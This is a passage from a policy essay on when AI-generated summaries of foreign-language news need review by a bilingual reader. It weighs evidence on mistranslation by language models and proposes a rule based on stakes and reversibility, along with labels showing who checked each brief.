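- Software misses culture and gesture. An Israeli interrogator came to believe a suspect because of an Arabic hand gesture.

The last objection is a good reason to keep interpreters for interrogations, but it has little to do with a newspaper summary. The argument about corrections depends on someone correcting every sentence, but a reviewer who reads only the passages behind the decisive claims has much less to do. The objection about training data is the one that best applies to briefs, and it is consistent with the poor results for low-resource languages in Ryu and colleagues' tests.

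The Institute also acknowledges problems with human linguists. Local translators in Vietnam altered what they translated to avoid upsetting their American employers, and US officers in Iraq were warned that interpreters might have an agenda. One former Army linguist said that many colleagues failed their annual recertification. Half of one Arabic team in Iraq were Korean linguists, and the team's members mostly did other work. The Institute proposes recruiting and training more people, which may well be right, but that will take years, and briefs have to be released in the meantime.

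Respond Crisis Translation, which provides human translators to refugees, objects from the perspective of the people affected. In 2025, for its *Lost in AI mistranslation*, eight linguists made 655 evaluations of how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani. Every model was less accurate in these languages than in English, and the answers in Kurdish and Pashto were the worst. Some of the Kurdish was nonsense. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which could alert the government that the person had fled.

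The linguists graded advice written in those languages, so the results don't give an error rate for English briefs of Farsi articles. They are more useful for deciding who should check. A Gemini-based judge graded the same answers and never marked "unsure", whereas the linguists often did when they assessed fairness. The judge found disparities in tone and empathy in 159 cases, while the linguists found them in 241. In several cases it credited an answer with a safety warning that wasn't there.

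Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in demand for human translators, and all three models are now old. But it also describes asylum claims that failed because mistranslated documents seemed inconsistent, a kind of harm that an average accuracy score would hide.

Both organizations argue against using AI without linguists, but neither shows that linguists' time is best spent translating everything from scratch. Suppose an office produces 200 briefs a day and a full bilingual review of each takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 67 hours, or about 11 linguists reading for six hours each. If only 15 of the briefs inform a decision that would be hard to undo, one linguist can review those in five hours and use the sixth hour to check a random sample of the rest. An office with no linguist can still use AI to learn what the press is covering, but its briefs can't support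 some decisions.

### A rule based on stakes and reversibility

A simple calculation shows why the decision matters more than the average quality of the system. If $p$ is the chance that a brief contains a critical error, $c$ the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, $L$ the loss if one gets through and $R$ the cost of the review, including any delay, then a review is worthwhile when

$$p\,c\,L > R.$$

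If one brief in 100 contains a critical error and a £20 review catches half of these errors, review pays for itself when an error would cost more than £4,000. Errors in many government decisions would cost more than that, so the number of briefs that can be reviewed usually depends on how many people can read the source language. Those reviewers should start with the briefs where the expected loss, $pL$, is highest.

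Reversibility lowers $L$. An official who postpones a meeting because of a bad brief can reschedule it when the error comes to light, but nobody can undo a missile strike. An office shouldn't rely on the formula for decisions like that, because a small error in its estimate of $p$ could lead it to skip a check it needed.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | No human check. *Example: choosing which articles to read in full* | Traced sources. *Example: quoting a foreign paper in a public statement* |
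| **High stakes** | Traced sources now, a bilingual reader as soon as possible. *Example: asking a clinic about a suspected outbreak* | A bilingual reader of the original, before anyone acts. *Example: boarding a ship or walking out of talks* |

**No human check.** The system can send these briefs out on its own if it runs the automatic comparison of names, numbers and dates. The main danger at this stage is that something important never gets read. Ticona and Anastasopoulos, in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, call urgency critical for sorting messages in a crisis. If translation makes an urgent warning sound routine, the system will rank it low, so someone should regularly read a few low-ranked articles.

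Every claim in a brief needs the original passage beside it. Someone other than the person who requested the brief should do the ten-minute check, and they don't need to read the source language. If a decisive claim doesn't match its passage, the brief has to wait until someone who reads that language can check it.

A bilingual reader checks the brief against the original, including for omissions that would change the decision, and signs for what they have read. A second model can't take their place, even if it agrees with the first. If no bilingual reader is available, the brief can still go out as a lead to investigate, but it can't be the sole basis for the decision.

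Emergencies need an exception, because a delayed warning can also kill people. If a Khmer news site reports a cluster of unexplained deaths, the health ministry should hear about it within minutes, with a clear statement that nobody has checked the translation. The ministry can then phone the province, alert a laboratory and get a team ready, because it can cancel those steps. But a Khmer speaker should read the article before the ministry closes a border.

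**The check a brief needs has to depend on the decision it supports, because a brief is often used for more than its author intended.** A summary sent out unchecked as background on Monday may be used on Thursday to argue for a military operation. Whoever wants to use it for a more serious purpose has to have it checked more thoroughly first. The person authorizing the action should ask for the name of someone who has read the original, and treat an answer like "it came through in the usual format" as a reason to stop.

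### What the label should say

Readers can't apply the rule unless the brief shows whether and how it was checked. An interviewee in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warned that AI may lead diplomats and defence attachés to think they have more, and more accurate, information than they do, and that its authoritative tone makes this worse. The label "AI-generated" is too vague to correct that impression, because it applies both to a brief that nobody has looked at and to one that a Persian speaker has compared with every source.

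A useful label gives the sources and their language, how the brief came about, who checked what, and which uses the office has cleared. For an invented brief on the inspections, it might read:

> AI wrote this brief from two Persian newspaper articles of 4 May. L. Martin, who does not read Persian, compared the main claims with a separate machine translation. Nobody who reads Persian has seen the articles. The brief is cleared for background use but not for decisions about the talks.

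After a bilingual review, the third sentence might become "S. Karimi read both articles in Persian and confirmed the threat, its condition and who made it." The names give a doubtful reader someone to call.

The label should go in the first lines of the text, where it is less likely to be lost when someone copies the brief into an email or has AI reformat it. If a later document reuses a claim, it should include that claim's label. If the model has added an inference, the warning should be in the sentence itself: "The articles do not say so, but the AI system inferred that inspections would stop in June."
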